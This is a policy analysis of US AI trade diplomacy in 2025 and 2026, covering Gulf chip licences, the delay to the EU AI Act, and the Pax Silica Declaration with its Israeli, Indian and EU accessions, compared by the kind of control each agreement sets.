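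The largest chip sales were to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which Trump visited the week his officials abandoned the caps. In Riyadh, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president announced a data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. Press reports described a preliminary plan for the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

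In return, the UAE promised to align its national security rules with those of the United States, including strong protections against diverting chips to other countries. It also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

Deliveries depended on export licences, which took months. In November, during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, the two governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The Commerce Department then approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips each to G42 and Humain, subject to strict security and reporting conditions. Each company's first licence was therefore about double the 17,000 or so next-generation chips that would have filled a country's basic cap under Biden's rule. (A company that BIS had vetted could have had a far larger allowance, so the change was smaller than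 the comparison suggests.)

These are the only deals of 2025 in which a partner's purchases clearly depended on an enforceable control, and that control comes from American law. If a buyer breaks the terms of its licence, the Commerce Department can revoke the licence and penalise the buyer, regardless of how much force the political agreement has. The conditions protect the chips from theft and diversion but do not set safety rules for the models that buyers train on them.

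### The EU's AI Act as a trade dispute

The August statement does not mention the AI Act, but US officials had been complaining about European digital law all year. In Paris, Vance attacked the EU's privacy law and its Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content. In April, the US mission in Brussels sent the Commission objections to a draft code of practice that would help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. The July executive order directed the State Department to analyse foreign "regulatory measures" that could make American AI less competitive.

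Washington backed these broad demands with threats. Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened to impose tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers that they would have to ease their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

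The Commission maintained throughout that its digital laws were not up for negotiation, but it made two notable retreats on AI in 2025. On the day of Vance's speech, it announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, saying that no agreement on the text was in sight. On 19 November, it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. The proposal would postpone them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys.

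The Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, several member states had not chosen authorities to enforce the rules, and Europe was worried about its competitiveness. These reasons are credible, since more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. American pressure probably made a delay more attractive, but the Commission had enough reasons at home to propose one without it.

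In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The Act is therefore only partly in force in late 2026. Its bans, such as the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore them since August 2026. The EU thus delayed conditions on particular uses but kept its safety rules for frontier models, which are the part of the Act most relevant to catastrophic risk. American businesses still want more changes. The *Joint Statement* (2026) by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope welcomed the implementation of the trade framework in July and called for progress on "outstanding barriers".

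### Whether the deals traded safety for sales

One argument for bilateral deals is that the Paris statement, which sixty governments and organisations signed, limits nothing. A text that China, the United States and the EU must all accept will tend to be vague, whereas a single partner can make a specific promise in exchange for something it wants. Selling chips can also preserve American influence, because a country that builds its data centres with Nvidia's products rather than Huawei's has to care about American export conditions. If the Diffusion Rule was pushing friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers, dropping its caps may have made supply controls more durable.

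Critics reply that AI risks cross borders and that separate sales agreements do not address them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shared risks require at least minimal global governance, including monitoring, information-sharing and emergency channels between governments. The 2025 deals provide these between a few pairs of countries at most. Blablová and colleagues are also concerned about dependence, calling the United States both the main enabler of European AI and its largest potential strategic vulnerability.

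Some also doubted that Washington would keep to its supply controls when money was at stake. In August 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some less powerful AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Members of Congress from both parties worried that chips sent to the Gulf would reach China, partly because G42 had used Huawei equipment before promising to remove it.

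The charge that Washington traded safety for sales is about half right. The United States dropped Biden's reporting order and its support for shared risk thresholds. But the deals kept supply controls and in places extended them, so they did not abandon the goal of keeping chips from China. Nor did they sacrifice binding international safety rules, which had never existed, since the Bletchley and Seoul declarations were voluntary too. Washington also missed a chance to ask the Gulf states to require safety testing of powerful models. Those states wanted chips badly enough to accept inspections, reporting duties and changes to their own security rules.

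## Pax Silica and the agreements with Israel and India, December 2025 to February 2026

At a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, Jacob Helberg of the State Department launched the first common text linking that year's bilateral deals. He called it Pax Silica, combining the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound refined into silicon for chips. Within ten weeks, Israel and India had each added a bilateral AI statement.

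### The Washington summit

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2025). Asia Times noted that the Netherlands and the UAE attended without signing, though some early reports counted them as founders. Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD sent guests (NE Global, *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*).

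The group therefore began without the Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the governments it most needed to control the supply of chips. Britain may have been a late addition, since *Trump enlists 5 allies to counter China on rare earths and tech*, a preview in E&E News, left it out.

Helberg told Politico, in remarks quoted by Asia Times, that Pax Silica would be to the AI age "what the G7 was to the industrial age". Members would work on aligning their export controls, screening foreign investments and securing choke points. He also hoped to block the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, by stopping Chinese buyers from acquiring ports, highways and other transport links. The State Department took a softer line in its fact sheet, quoted by LatestLY (2025), calling Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" and denying that the aim was to isolate anyone.

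### What the declaration commits its signatories to

The official Australian copy, Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), has twelve short paragraphs. Most of them state beliefs. The governments affirm that they want prosperity and economic security, recognise that AI is reshaping supply chains, and express confidence in private industry. Five passages describe things that a government might actually do:

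- They "encourage efforts to partner" on each layer of the supply chain, from software and frontier models through networks and chips to minerals and energy.
- They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This comes closest to a promise of chips and models, but the declaration does not define a trusted partner, and to endeavour is only to try.
- They "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology. Each government keeps its own rules, so one with weak export controls has nothing to change.
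- They intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices such as dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices), and to cooperate on investment security.
- They seek to build "trusted" communication systems, fibre-optic cables and data centres.

Helberg told Politico that the group was committed to a process for aligning export controls, but the declaration contains neither the term "export controls" nor the word "China". The text has no disclaimer of legal force, but verbs like "intend", "endeavor" and "seek" indicate that it is not meant to be binding.

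NE Global printed a harsher version as the complete declaration. It includes a paragraph, absent from the official text, invoking Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy. It refers to "coercive" dependencies where the official text has "excessive" ones, and to "state-backed" overcapacity where the official text has only overcapacity. The most important difference is that governments in this version seek to use "only" trusted networks that are free from control by "countries or entities of concern". That would have come close to a pledge to exclude Chinese equipment.

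The origin of the harsher wording is unclear, but it may have been an American draft that partners toned down. If so, they did it before the summit, because the milder text accompanies the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which the two governments signed on 11 December. The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* also has the milder wording, so the terms apparently did not harden as the group grew. American officials seem to have dropped the phrase "countries of concern" from the joint text but kept the aim, since the State Department's fact sheet still refers to keeping sensitive technology from such countries in those words.

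The declaration barely addresses safety. It mentions "trustworthy systems" once, without explaining what makes a system trustworthy, and treats frontier models as one layer of the supply chain. It has no clause on testing models, reporting incidents or keeping dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. All seven founders had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. They did not withdraw that warning in Washington, but they formed the new group to address a different problem.

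The founders also created no secretariat, budget, deadline or means of verification. If a member let its companies sell advanced chips to China, it would not break any definite promise in the declaration, though it might still face penalties under US law.

Critics noticed the vagueness at once. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found the membership criteria unclear and doubted that an "America First" government could reassure its partners. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* pointed to the lack of private projects, incentives and working mechanisms. It also urged the administration to stabilise its tariffs, because partners understandably had little confidence that the United States would stick to its policies.

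The vagueness let governments join without changing any law or openly breaking with China, which helps explain why the group grew so quickly in 2026. Some founders also had industrial plans of their own to promote, and signing pleased Washington without interfering with those plans. Asia Times notes that South Korea had just announced plans for ten new chip factories, and that 22 new investors were joining Rapidus, Japan's attempt to manufacture the most advanced chips.

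### The agreement with Israel

Israel was the first partner to follow the declaration with a bilateral AI statement. Helberg launched it on 16 January 2026 at the City of David, an archaeological site in Jerusalem. JNS's *US, Israel launch strategic partnership on AI in Jerusalem* (2026) reports that he was joined by the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, the Israeli foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, and the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, reserve brigadier general Erez Askal. The Israeli prime minister's office called Israel the first country to sign a joint AI declaration with the United States, according to Report's *Israel becomes first country to sign joint AI declaration with US*. That can be true only within Pax Silica, because Britain, Japan and South Korea had all signed technology deals covering AI in 2025.

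In the joint statement, the two governments "intend to continue" their partnership through joint research, development, investment and commercialisation. Israel National News' *Strategic Partnership between US and israel* gives the list of fields:

- artificial intelligence
- semiconductors and advanced computing infrastructure
- energy technologies and storage
- space
- additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing)
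- "edge innovation"

Askal said the partnership would include joint applied AI laboratories in Israel for researchers and companies from both countries, according to Steidler's *Israel and America Up Their AI Collaboration*.

Askal and Helberg also signed a memorandum of understanding that month that includes the most ambitious project, a technology park called Fort Foundry One. Under the memorandum's text, as described in Globes' *US tech park in Negev may have nuclear power plant*, Israel would set aside 16,000 dunams (about 4,000 acres) for the park, either in the Negev desert or near the Gaza border. The United States would receive a 99-year lease, run the park from day to day and provide most of the investment, while Israel would keep sovereignty over the land. The park would mainly make chips and serve as an AI centre, according to bne IntelliNews' *US to build AI park and nuclear energy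 facility in southern Israel*.

The plan was at an early stage, as the memorandum left open which of two regions the park would be in. An advanced chip factory also usually takes years to build and costs more than $10 billion. An American-Israeli AI hub later planned for the Negev is called Project Spire. *U.S.-Israel AI Hub Planned in Negev Amid Global Tech Race* traces that project to the January agreements too, so it may be the same park under a new name.

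Israel's main contribution to Pax Silica is its engineers. Nvidia's networking equipment, which links thousands of AI processors into one system, comes largely from Mellanox, an Israeli company that Nvidia bought in 2020. Israel also has a large cybersecurity industry, staffed partly by veterans of its military intelligence, and its armed forces have used AI extensively in recent wars. Cybersecurity skills could be especially useful to Pax Silica because data centres and model weights are obvious targets for theft.

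In return, Israel wants a secure supply of advanced chips and models, which it could not count on after Biden's caps. The declaration uses the word "endeavor" and the joint statement uses "intend", so neither guarantees that supply. The park might make it more secure, since Washington would probably be more willing to allow large numbers of chips at a site managed by Americans. But depending on the terms of the lease, Americans might also decide who could use the chips.

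Israel may also have to change how it treats Chinese investors. Israel Trade (2026), the country's trade office in Australia, lists coordinated investment screening among Pax Silica's commitments, to keep adversaries from gaining control of sensitive technology infrastructure. The declaration itself is vaguer. Still, a Chinese state-owned company operates a port terminal in Haifa, and Helberg wanted to keep ports out of Chinese control.

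Helberg said in Jerusalem that shared supply chains are "more powerful than shared ideology", according to i24NEWS's *Washington and Jerusalem sign landmark AI and critical technologies pact*. If he is right, Israel has good reason to make itself useful to American industry rather than rely only on its friends in American politics.

### Why India was absent and then joined

India did not join Pax Silica in December. Jairam Ramesh, a senior figure in the opposition Congress party, linked its exclusion to a "sharp downturn" in relations between Trump and Modi since 10 May 2025, Asianet Newsable reported. Trump had announced a ceasefire between India and Pakistan that day and claimed credit for it, which Indian officials disputed. A few days after the summit, Helberg rejected Ramesh's explanation, saying that trade talks with India were "completely separate" and calling the country a "highly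 strategic potential partner", according to IANS's *US says India remains 'key partner' despite not joining Pax Silica*.

Another explanation is that India had less to offer. CEPA observes that most of the founders hold a choke point in the AI supply chain, and India holds none. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) rates India's capabilities as modest at nearly every layer of the package that Washington wants to export, from chips to cloud services. But this can't be the full explanation, because India's industry had hardly changed by January 2026, when the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that India would be invited.

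The order of events partly supports both Helberg and Ramesh. Gor made his announcement while the tariff dispute was unresolved, so Washington did not wait for a trade deal before inviting India. But India signed only after the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) announced, in early February, a framework for an interim trade agreement that cut the American tariff on many Indian goods from 50 to 18 per cent. India signed the Pax Silica Declaration two weeks later, on 20 February, the last day of the AI summit it was hosting in New Delhi. The summit produced a separate and much broader declaration. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) presented the signing as another indication that the two countries were resetting relations after a turbulent year.

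The trade deal overlaps in subject with the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI statement that India signed with it, though neither document mentions the deal. The trade framework provides for more trade in AI processors and for cooperation on export controls. It also says that both countries "will" establish rules of origin, which determine where a product counts as coming from. Such rules can stop Chinese goods from entering the United States at India's lower tariff after minor processing in an Indian factory. Bhandari notes that other American trade deals of the period mention only a right to set rules of origin, and thinks the stricter wording will help India prove itself a trustworthy partner.

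Within hours of the signing in New Delhi, the US Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and he announced a global levy of 10 per cent in their place, The Wire reported. The tariff rate that India had negotiated lost much of its value, but India stayed in Pax Silica, so tariff relief was probably not its only reason for joining.

Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, describes what each side had to gain. Shortages in 2025 had shown how much the world depends on China to refine minerals, and Washington saw India as a possible alternative. It also valued India's engineers and its huge market. India wanted computing power and American investment, such as Google's planned $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. India also does a good deal of the design work for other countries' chips. India's World's *Inside the Tent* argues on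 those grounds that Pax Silica had to include India.

### The AI statement with India

India signed the common declaration and a bilateral addendum, the joint statement on the US-India AI Opportunity Partnership. Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) prints the addendum. In its preamble, the two governments dismiss much of the earlier debate about AI safety. They want to move beyond "the paralysis of fear", and they say that a significant risk for "the free world" is failing to lead in AI, rather than AI's advancement. "The free world" is a striking phrase for India to sign, since it refused to join either bloc during the Cold War.

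The statement then sets out three priorities:

- On regulation, both governments "pledge to adopt and mainstream" rules that promote innovation and investment, so that developers can test and deploy AI quickly.
- On infrastructure, they plan to explore joint projects in energy, critical minerals, skilled labour and semiconductors under Pax Silica.
- On private enterprise, they will try to ease cross-border venture capital and research partnerships. They also intend to support investment in data centres and to cooperate on "access to compute and processors for AI".

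The governments used "pledge", a stronger verb than any in the Pax Silica Declaration, for their promise to keep regulation friendly to industry. The promise required little change from India at the time, because India had already chosen in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures rather than a new AI act. A future Indian government could still require safety tests for frontier models, since the statement is not binding and also calls for "secure and trusted" AI. However, American companies that disliked the tests could cite the statement against them.

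The pledge was dropped when Washington took the idea to a larger group. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, June 2026), governments only "support" such policies. The statement also omits the earlier lines about fear and the free world.

The AI statement also has fewer security conditions than the TRUST initiative of a year earlier. It repeats TRUST's line on processors almost word for word but omits the conditions attached to it. India still agreed to some of those conditions in the Pax Silica Declaration and the trade framework.

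It is less clear that India gained any chips. Washington had dropped Biden's caps on India nine months before the two agreements, and the statement allocates no processors to India and contains no promise to exempt it from any replacement rule. Mohan nevertheless calls the agreements a turning point and says that Trump was "effectively upgrading India" from its capped tier under Biden. Bhandari is more cautious and advises Indians to "hold our applause" until the governments work out the details.

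### Membership and strategic autonomy

India's foreign policy rests on strategic autonomy, which means working with every major power while avoiding commitments that would let any of them dictate its choices. This policy developed out of India's Cold War non-alignment. Joining a US-led group that aims to compete with China looks like a departure from strategic autonomy, particularly since in 2026 India chairs BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia.

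The two are easier to reconcile because the declaration is not binding, does not name China and does not require India to exclude Chinese suppliers. Bhandari expects that if India does bar them from its AI supply chain, it will do so for its own reasons and not at Washington's request, as it did when it limited Huawei's role in its telecoms networks. India also signs AI texts with other governments, such as the *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (PMIndia). At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, an Indian official said that his country was not over-dependent on "any one geography or any one source of supply" for technology (South Asian Herald, 2026).

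That claim is hard to accept for AI hardware. The Indian government offers researchers and companies low-cost computing, but Bhandari points out that it runs on Nvidia and Google processors. China offers little alternative for the moment, because American export controls have left its chipmakers short of machines and struggling to meet demand at home. Some Indian companies are among the world's ten largest suppliers of the backup power systems and switchgear that big data centres need, but this gives India far less bargaining power than the Netherlands gets from ASML.

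India has therefore kept its diplomatic freedom while depending on American technology. Bhandari thinks Washington should at least assure India that it will not arbitrarily withdraw technology India has adopted. The February texts contain no such assurance, and access to American models became the subject of a separate negotiation later in the year.

### The agreements compared by kind of control

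| Kind of control | Pax Silica Declaration | Israel, January 2026 | India, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply controls | Cooperation on enforcing each member's own rules; investment security | No new limits reported; US management of the planned park | None in the AI statement; export-control cooperation and rules of origin in the trade framework |
| Access controls | An effort to give "trusted partners" access to AI technology | Joint laboratories, with no reported guarantee of access to models | Cooperation on access to processors, with no guarantee of access to models |
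| Safety rules | None | None reported | None; a pledge of pro-innovation regulation |
| Use limits | None | None reported | None |

The two bilateral deals would affect supply controls differently. If Israel and the United States build the park, American managers could track the chips there directly, much as the Gulf licences require companies to report on theirs. India is too large a market for that approach. Its chips will be spread among many companies and data centres, so preventing diversion to China will depend on Indian customs officers, company records and the government's willingness to act on American tips. A promise to cooperate on export controls therefore matters more from India, but it is also harder to check.

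The United States gave up very little control over access to chips and models. Its laws still let it restrict either country's access, and neither country gained a right to notice or compensation. The imbalance is greater for India, which has more people and companies relying on foreign models and fewer engineers doing the kinds of chip work that American firms would struggle to replace.

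## The European Union joins, March to June 2026

The EU attended the December summit only as a guest, and it took longer than Israel or India to sign the Pax Silica declaration. The Commission needed the approval of the 27 member governments to join, and several of them doubted that Pax Silica would serve European interests. It asked for their approval in March 2026 and signed in late June.

### The request for a mandate

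A non-binding text like the Pax Silica Declaration avoids the EU's long procedure for making binding agreements, but the Commission still cannot sign one alone. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that signing even a non-binding agreement with another country is a policy choice for the Council of the EU to make. The Commission therefore normally asks the Council before it opens talks and again before it signs. A document list from the Austrian Parliament (2026) labels the Pax Silica request "NBI (1st step)", where NBI means non-binding instrument. The Council also authorised a memorandum on critical minerals as a non-binding instrument.

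The governments' ambassadors in Brussels do most of the bargaining. Ministers then adopt the result without debate at the next Council meeting, whatever its subject. The ambassadors were to consider Pax Silica on 27 March, and agriculture and fisheries ministers were to confirm the decision three days later, as Paulic reported in *European Commission expected to receive green light from Member States* for the news agency Agence Europe. One of her sources expected the request to pass.

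The decision on the Commission's plan was postponed. The plan had broad support, but France would have voted against it, according to Paulic's *France requests more time*. French diplomats disputed that they had acted alone. They told Agence Europe that seven other countries had also asked for clarification and objected to Washington's refusal to negotiate (*France disputes that it is only EU country behind postponement*, 2026). That is plausible, because the Council decides by qualified majority by default, and one country's vote would not normally block a decision. But the chair of a meeting often prefers to wait rather than outvote a large member.

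Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency, still had no new date when officials met on 16 April. The Commission and the State Department hoped for a signing event in mid-May, according to Paulic's *no new date for green light from EU27*, but they missed that date too.

### What the governments disagreed about

France feared that Pax Silica would mainly serve American economic interests. It pointed to governance centred on the United States and to the risk that American technology would become too dominant. In April it also asked how much say the EU would really have in running the group. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France even described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe.

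France and several other governments shared some of these doubts. They asked whether joining could limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules, particularly on export controls and the screening of foreign investment, according to Euronews (2026). The declaration mentions only cooperation on investment security and on enforcing each member's own policies. But in its AI Action Plan, the US had threatened allies with tariffs and extraterritorial rules if they did not copy American export controls, so governments had reason to worry about how it would use the group.

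Italy, Finland, Denmark, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands wanted to sign promptly. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands argued that the EU should present a united front towards Washington. The sceptics also worried about unity, and some feared that the United States would try to divide the member states. They wanted a firmer commitment to unity in the mandate before anyone signed, while the supporters thought delay was the bigger danger. Events partly supported the latter view, as Finland had joined by itself by mid-April, and The Next Web counted Greece and Sweden as individual signatories by the time the EU was about to join.

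The Commission mainly argued that the EU needed more resilient supply chains and should build them with its most important partners. Gallium supplies, for example, depend on China, the dominant producer, which uses export licences to decide who gets the metal. SEMI Europe, the chip industry's trade association, reports in its *EU Policy Brief* (2026) that China's gallium exports fell to 3 kilograms worldwide in April. European buyers went two months without meaningful supplies, and when exports picked up in May, 6,000 of the 6,200 kilograms went to Japan.

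Pax Silica could not quickly remedy this because it had no gallium stockpile to share. The G7 was further along: it planned to coordinate stockpiling and aimed to rely on no single outside supplier for more than 60 per cent of such minerals by 2030. France and others therefore had a practical reason to ask how the new group would fit with the G7.

### The assurances

The Commission took these questions to the State Department and then set out its position in a written statement to the Council. Agence Europe, which saw the document, described it in *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. Together with what the Commission had told governments in April, it gave the following answers:

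| Concern | What the Commission offered |
|---|---|
| Legal or financial obligations | American assurances that there were none |
| Control of exports and investment screening | The EU's existing regulations on both would continue to apply |
| The Council's role | Regular reports to the Council, and requests for its guidance on Pax Silica meetings and any change in the initiative |
| Division among member states | A promise to work with the Council to "maintain EU unity" |
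| Overlap with the G7 | American commitments that Pax Silica would complement the G7 and not replace it |
| Access to advanced chips | A plan to ask Washington to confirm it |

The answer on exports and investment protects EU law but can't stop American officials from pressing individual governments, which they could do with or without Pax Silica. The promise to consult the Council is more useful to the sceptics because it gives France a chance to object if the group takes on new tasks, although the Commission only has to seek guidance.

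The last answer is the weakest. The Commission told governments that it was joining on the understanding that the August 2025 joint statement with the United States "guaranteed" the EU's access to advanced chips, but that statement contains only a conditional American promise to try to ease chip exports. The Commission's plan to seek confirmation of access "without any export restrictions" suggests that its officials knew the guarantee was not secure. Its later announcement of the signature mentions no such confirmation. In the same month, as The National reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut foreigners off from its latest models.

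France stopped resisting even though it got only safeguards on process and no reported change to the declaration. The ambassadors approved the mandate on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026), and the Council scheduled formal adoption for 8 June. France probably had little to gain by keeping the EU out, since several member states were already in the group or about to join.

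On the day of the ambassadors' vote, the Commission published a package of proposals on "tech sovereignty", meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. One of them, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance and use these to decide which services public bodies may buy. The details could greatly affect Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Critics cited the package as proof that the EU was contradicting itself. The Commission replies in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that international cooperation contributes to sovereignty. This is reasonable for chips, because Europe can't make enough advanced ones by itself, but less convincing for cloud services, where the package favours European suppliers over the American companies that Washington wants to promote.

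### What a signature "on behalf of the EU" means

A senior Commission official travelled to the United States on 23 June to sign the declaration. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed two days later that the Council had given its mandate, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). The Commission said it had signed "on behalf of the EU".

The signature lets the Commission take part in Pax Silica meetings on matters where the EU has powers. It also creates a political expectation that the EU will not work against the declaration's aims. For instance, American officials could complain if the EU subsidised a telecoms project that used Chinese equipment, but they could not bring a legal claim. The signature does not oblige the EU to spend money or change a law.

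The signature also did not move any power from national governments to Brussels. The Commission said in its statement that participation does not affect how the EU treaties divide powers between the two. EU law sets a common list of goods that need an export licence, but national authorities issue the licences. Each government also decides whether to block a foreign investment, though the Commission can give an opinion. The Commission therefore could not promise Washington tighter limits on ASML's sales to China.

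This division of powers helps explain why some member states also signed for themselves. The five that had done so by the end of June were Finland, Sweden, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. France had not. The EU's signature covers France only in areas of EU competence, and even there it gives Washington no enforceable claim on the French government.

The separate signatures weakened the united front that Germany and the Netherlands had asked for, because American officials could now deal with them directly inside the group. But a group concerned with supply controls would have achieved little with the Commission alone, given what the Dutch control. Joining Pax Silica evidently did not settle the dispute over selling chipmaking equipment to China. SEMI Europe reports that while the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington for the signing, he also met the commerce secretary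 and members of Congress to raise concerns about the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that would press allies to match American limits on those sales.

### The June summit

The second Pax Silica summit took place in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Helberg announced that the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had joined, and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign that week. He also suggested that Italy would follow soon, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

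Reports differ on the number of signatories. Jewish Insider gives 22, while Helberg said 24 the next day, in Prokerala's *PaxSilica alliance expands to 24 countries* (2026). Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department named ten new members, not nine, which may explain part of the difference.

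The new members strengthened the group more in some parts of the supply chain than in others. The Netherlands brought ASML, and Germany brought the companies that make the lasers and mirrors for ASML's machines. Chile and Argentina have large reserves of lithium, which is used in batteries. Kazakhstan mines uranium and several critical minerals, and Panama runs the Panama Canal.

Helberg wanted the group to produce projects rather than more texts. He called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", IANS reported. The summit's main announcements were:

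- Pax Pass, a platform to speed up shipments of AI hardware and other important goods through Panama, with $50 million in American aid.
- The Foundry School, a course in advanced manufacturing that Stanford University would develop for member countries.
- An economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies.
- A first three-way economic dialogue between the United States, Israel and the UAE.

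Pax Pass has the clearest connection to AI controls. It would combine advance approval of shippers with cargo checks and automated risk assessment. Bean points out that tracking goods in real time could also help officials enforce export controls on chips. A later phase would extend the platform to India and to some countries outside Pax Silica, such as Indonesia. If it worked, honest shippers would have a reason to cooperate because their goods would move faster. The United States would also know more about where chips go, although smugglers could still use other routes.

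In February the UAE company G42 proposed a more ambitious system, which would continuously show where American AI chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. It would rely on cryptographic records instead of periodic audits, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). G42 offered the system as a model for other Pax Silica members. It would provide some of the verification that the declaration lacks, but G42 would be monitoring its own data centres, so other governments would need to be able to check the records independently. The summit did not make such a system a condition of membership.

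### The AI Opportunity statement and who signed it

At the same summit, 35 governments signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, the wider version of the text India had signed in February. Governments outside Pax Silica could also sign, and Bahrain's ambassador did.

Two sentences of the statement deal with regulation. The governments "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" that advance innovation and promote investment. They also "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" that lets companies and others "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems", in the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The rest of the statement covers cooperation on energy, minerals, skills and chips, and investment in data centres. The governments also plan to explore exporting their AI technology together and to advance trusted models, both open and closed.

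It is not confirmed that the EU signed this second text. The State Department published the full list of signatories on 26 June, according to MLex, but press coverage named only some of them. Japan, India, Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE certainly signed. The Commission's announcement and its spokesman mentioned only the Pax Silica Declaration, which was also the subject of the Council's mandate. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), counts 35 "countries and regions" as signatories, so at least one might not be a state. Middle East AI News reports that every Pax Silica member signed, which would include the EU and the five member states, but this is weak evidence because it also mistakes the 35 signatories for the group's membership.

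Signing the AI Opportunity statement, unlike signing the declaration, means endorsing a view of how to regulate AI. This difference matters for the EU because it has the strictest AI law of any government in Pax Silica.

### Whether the statement conflicts with the AI Act

The statement's wording is milder than MLex's summary of it. MLex describes a commitment to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations", which would put the statement in direct conflict with the AI Act, but the text contains no comparison of growth with strict rules, no call to repeal laws and no objection to testing models before release. It also does not define "pro-growth", so each government can decide whether its own laws qualify.

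The Commission could make a decent case that the AI Act does. Supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated purposes. Member states must set up regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try out AI systems under official supervision before selling them, and small companies get priority access. The statement's phrase "secure and trusted" also leaves room for safety rules, since a company has to show somehow that its system deserves trust.

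An American developer could reply that the Act's safety duties make deploying AI slower and more expensive. The statement provides no way to decide how much delay is compatible with a pro-growth policy, so a government could sign it and either keep the whole Act or repeal half of it.

There is no legal conflict, regardless of who signed, because a non-binding statement cannot override an EU regulation and the Commission cannot amend the Act without the Parliament and the Council. According to the assurances on Pax Silica, cooperation also leaves the EU's "regulatory autonomy" intact.

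The political conflict is more serious. The summit came about five weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. If the EU or a large member state had just endorsed a pro-growth approach, a company facing a fine could quote that endorsement in its defence, and Washington could cite it in trade talks. The endorsement might make officials more cautious about the first cases, even though it would not be a strong legal argument.

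Helberg was open about wanting to influence this debate. According to Brussels Report (2026), he told the Financial Times that Pax Silica would promote "innovation sovereignty" and offer an alternative to efforts such as the UN's Global Digital Compact. In his view, "digital sovereignty" leads countries to waste money building the same things separately. He has a point about cost, since few countries could afford their own advanced chip industry. But sovereignty also means not depending on systems that another government can switch off, and sharing costs with the United States does not remove that risk.

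### How much joining changed

There is a strong case that the EU's signature changed little. The declaration is not binding, and the Commission specifically protected the EU's existing rules on exports and investment. The EU had already gone further on technology security in its August 2025 statement with Washington, and it gained no firm right to chips in June 2026. Bean supports Pax Silica and considers it the best-placed group of its kind, but he found few tangible results after the summit and urged Washington to announce real investments by the group's first anniversary in December.

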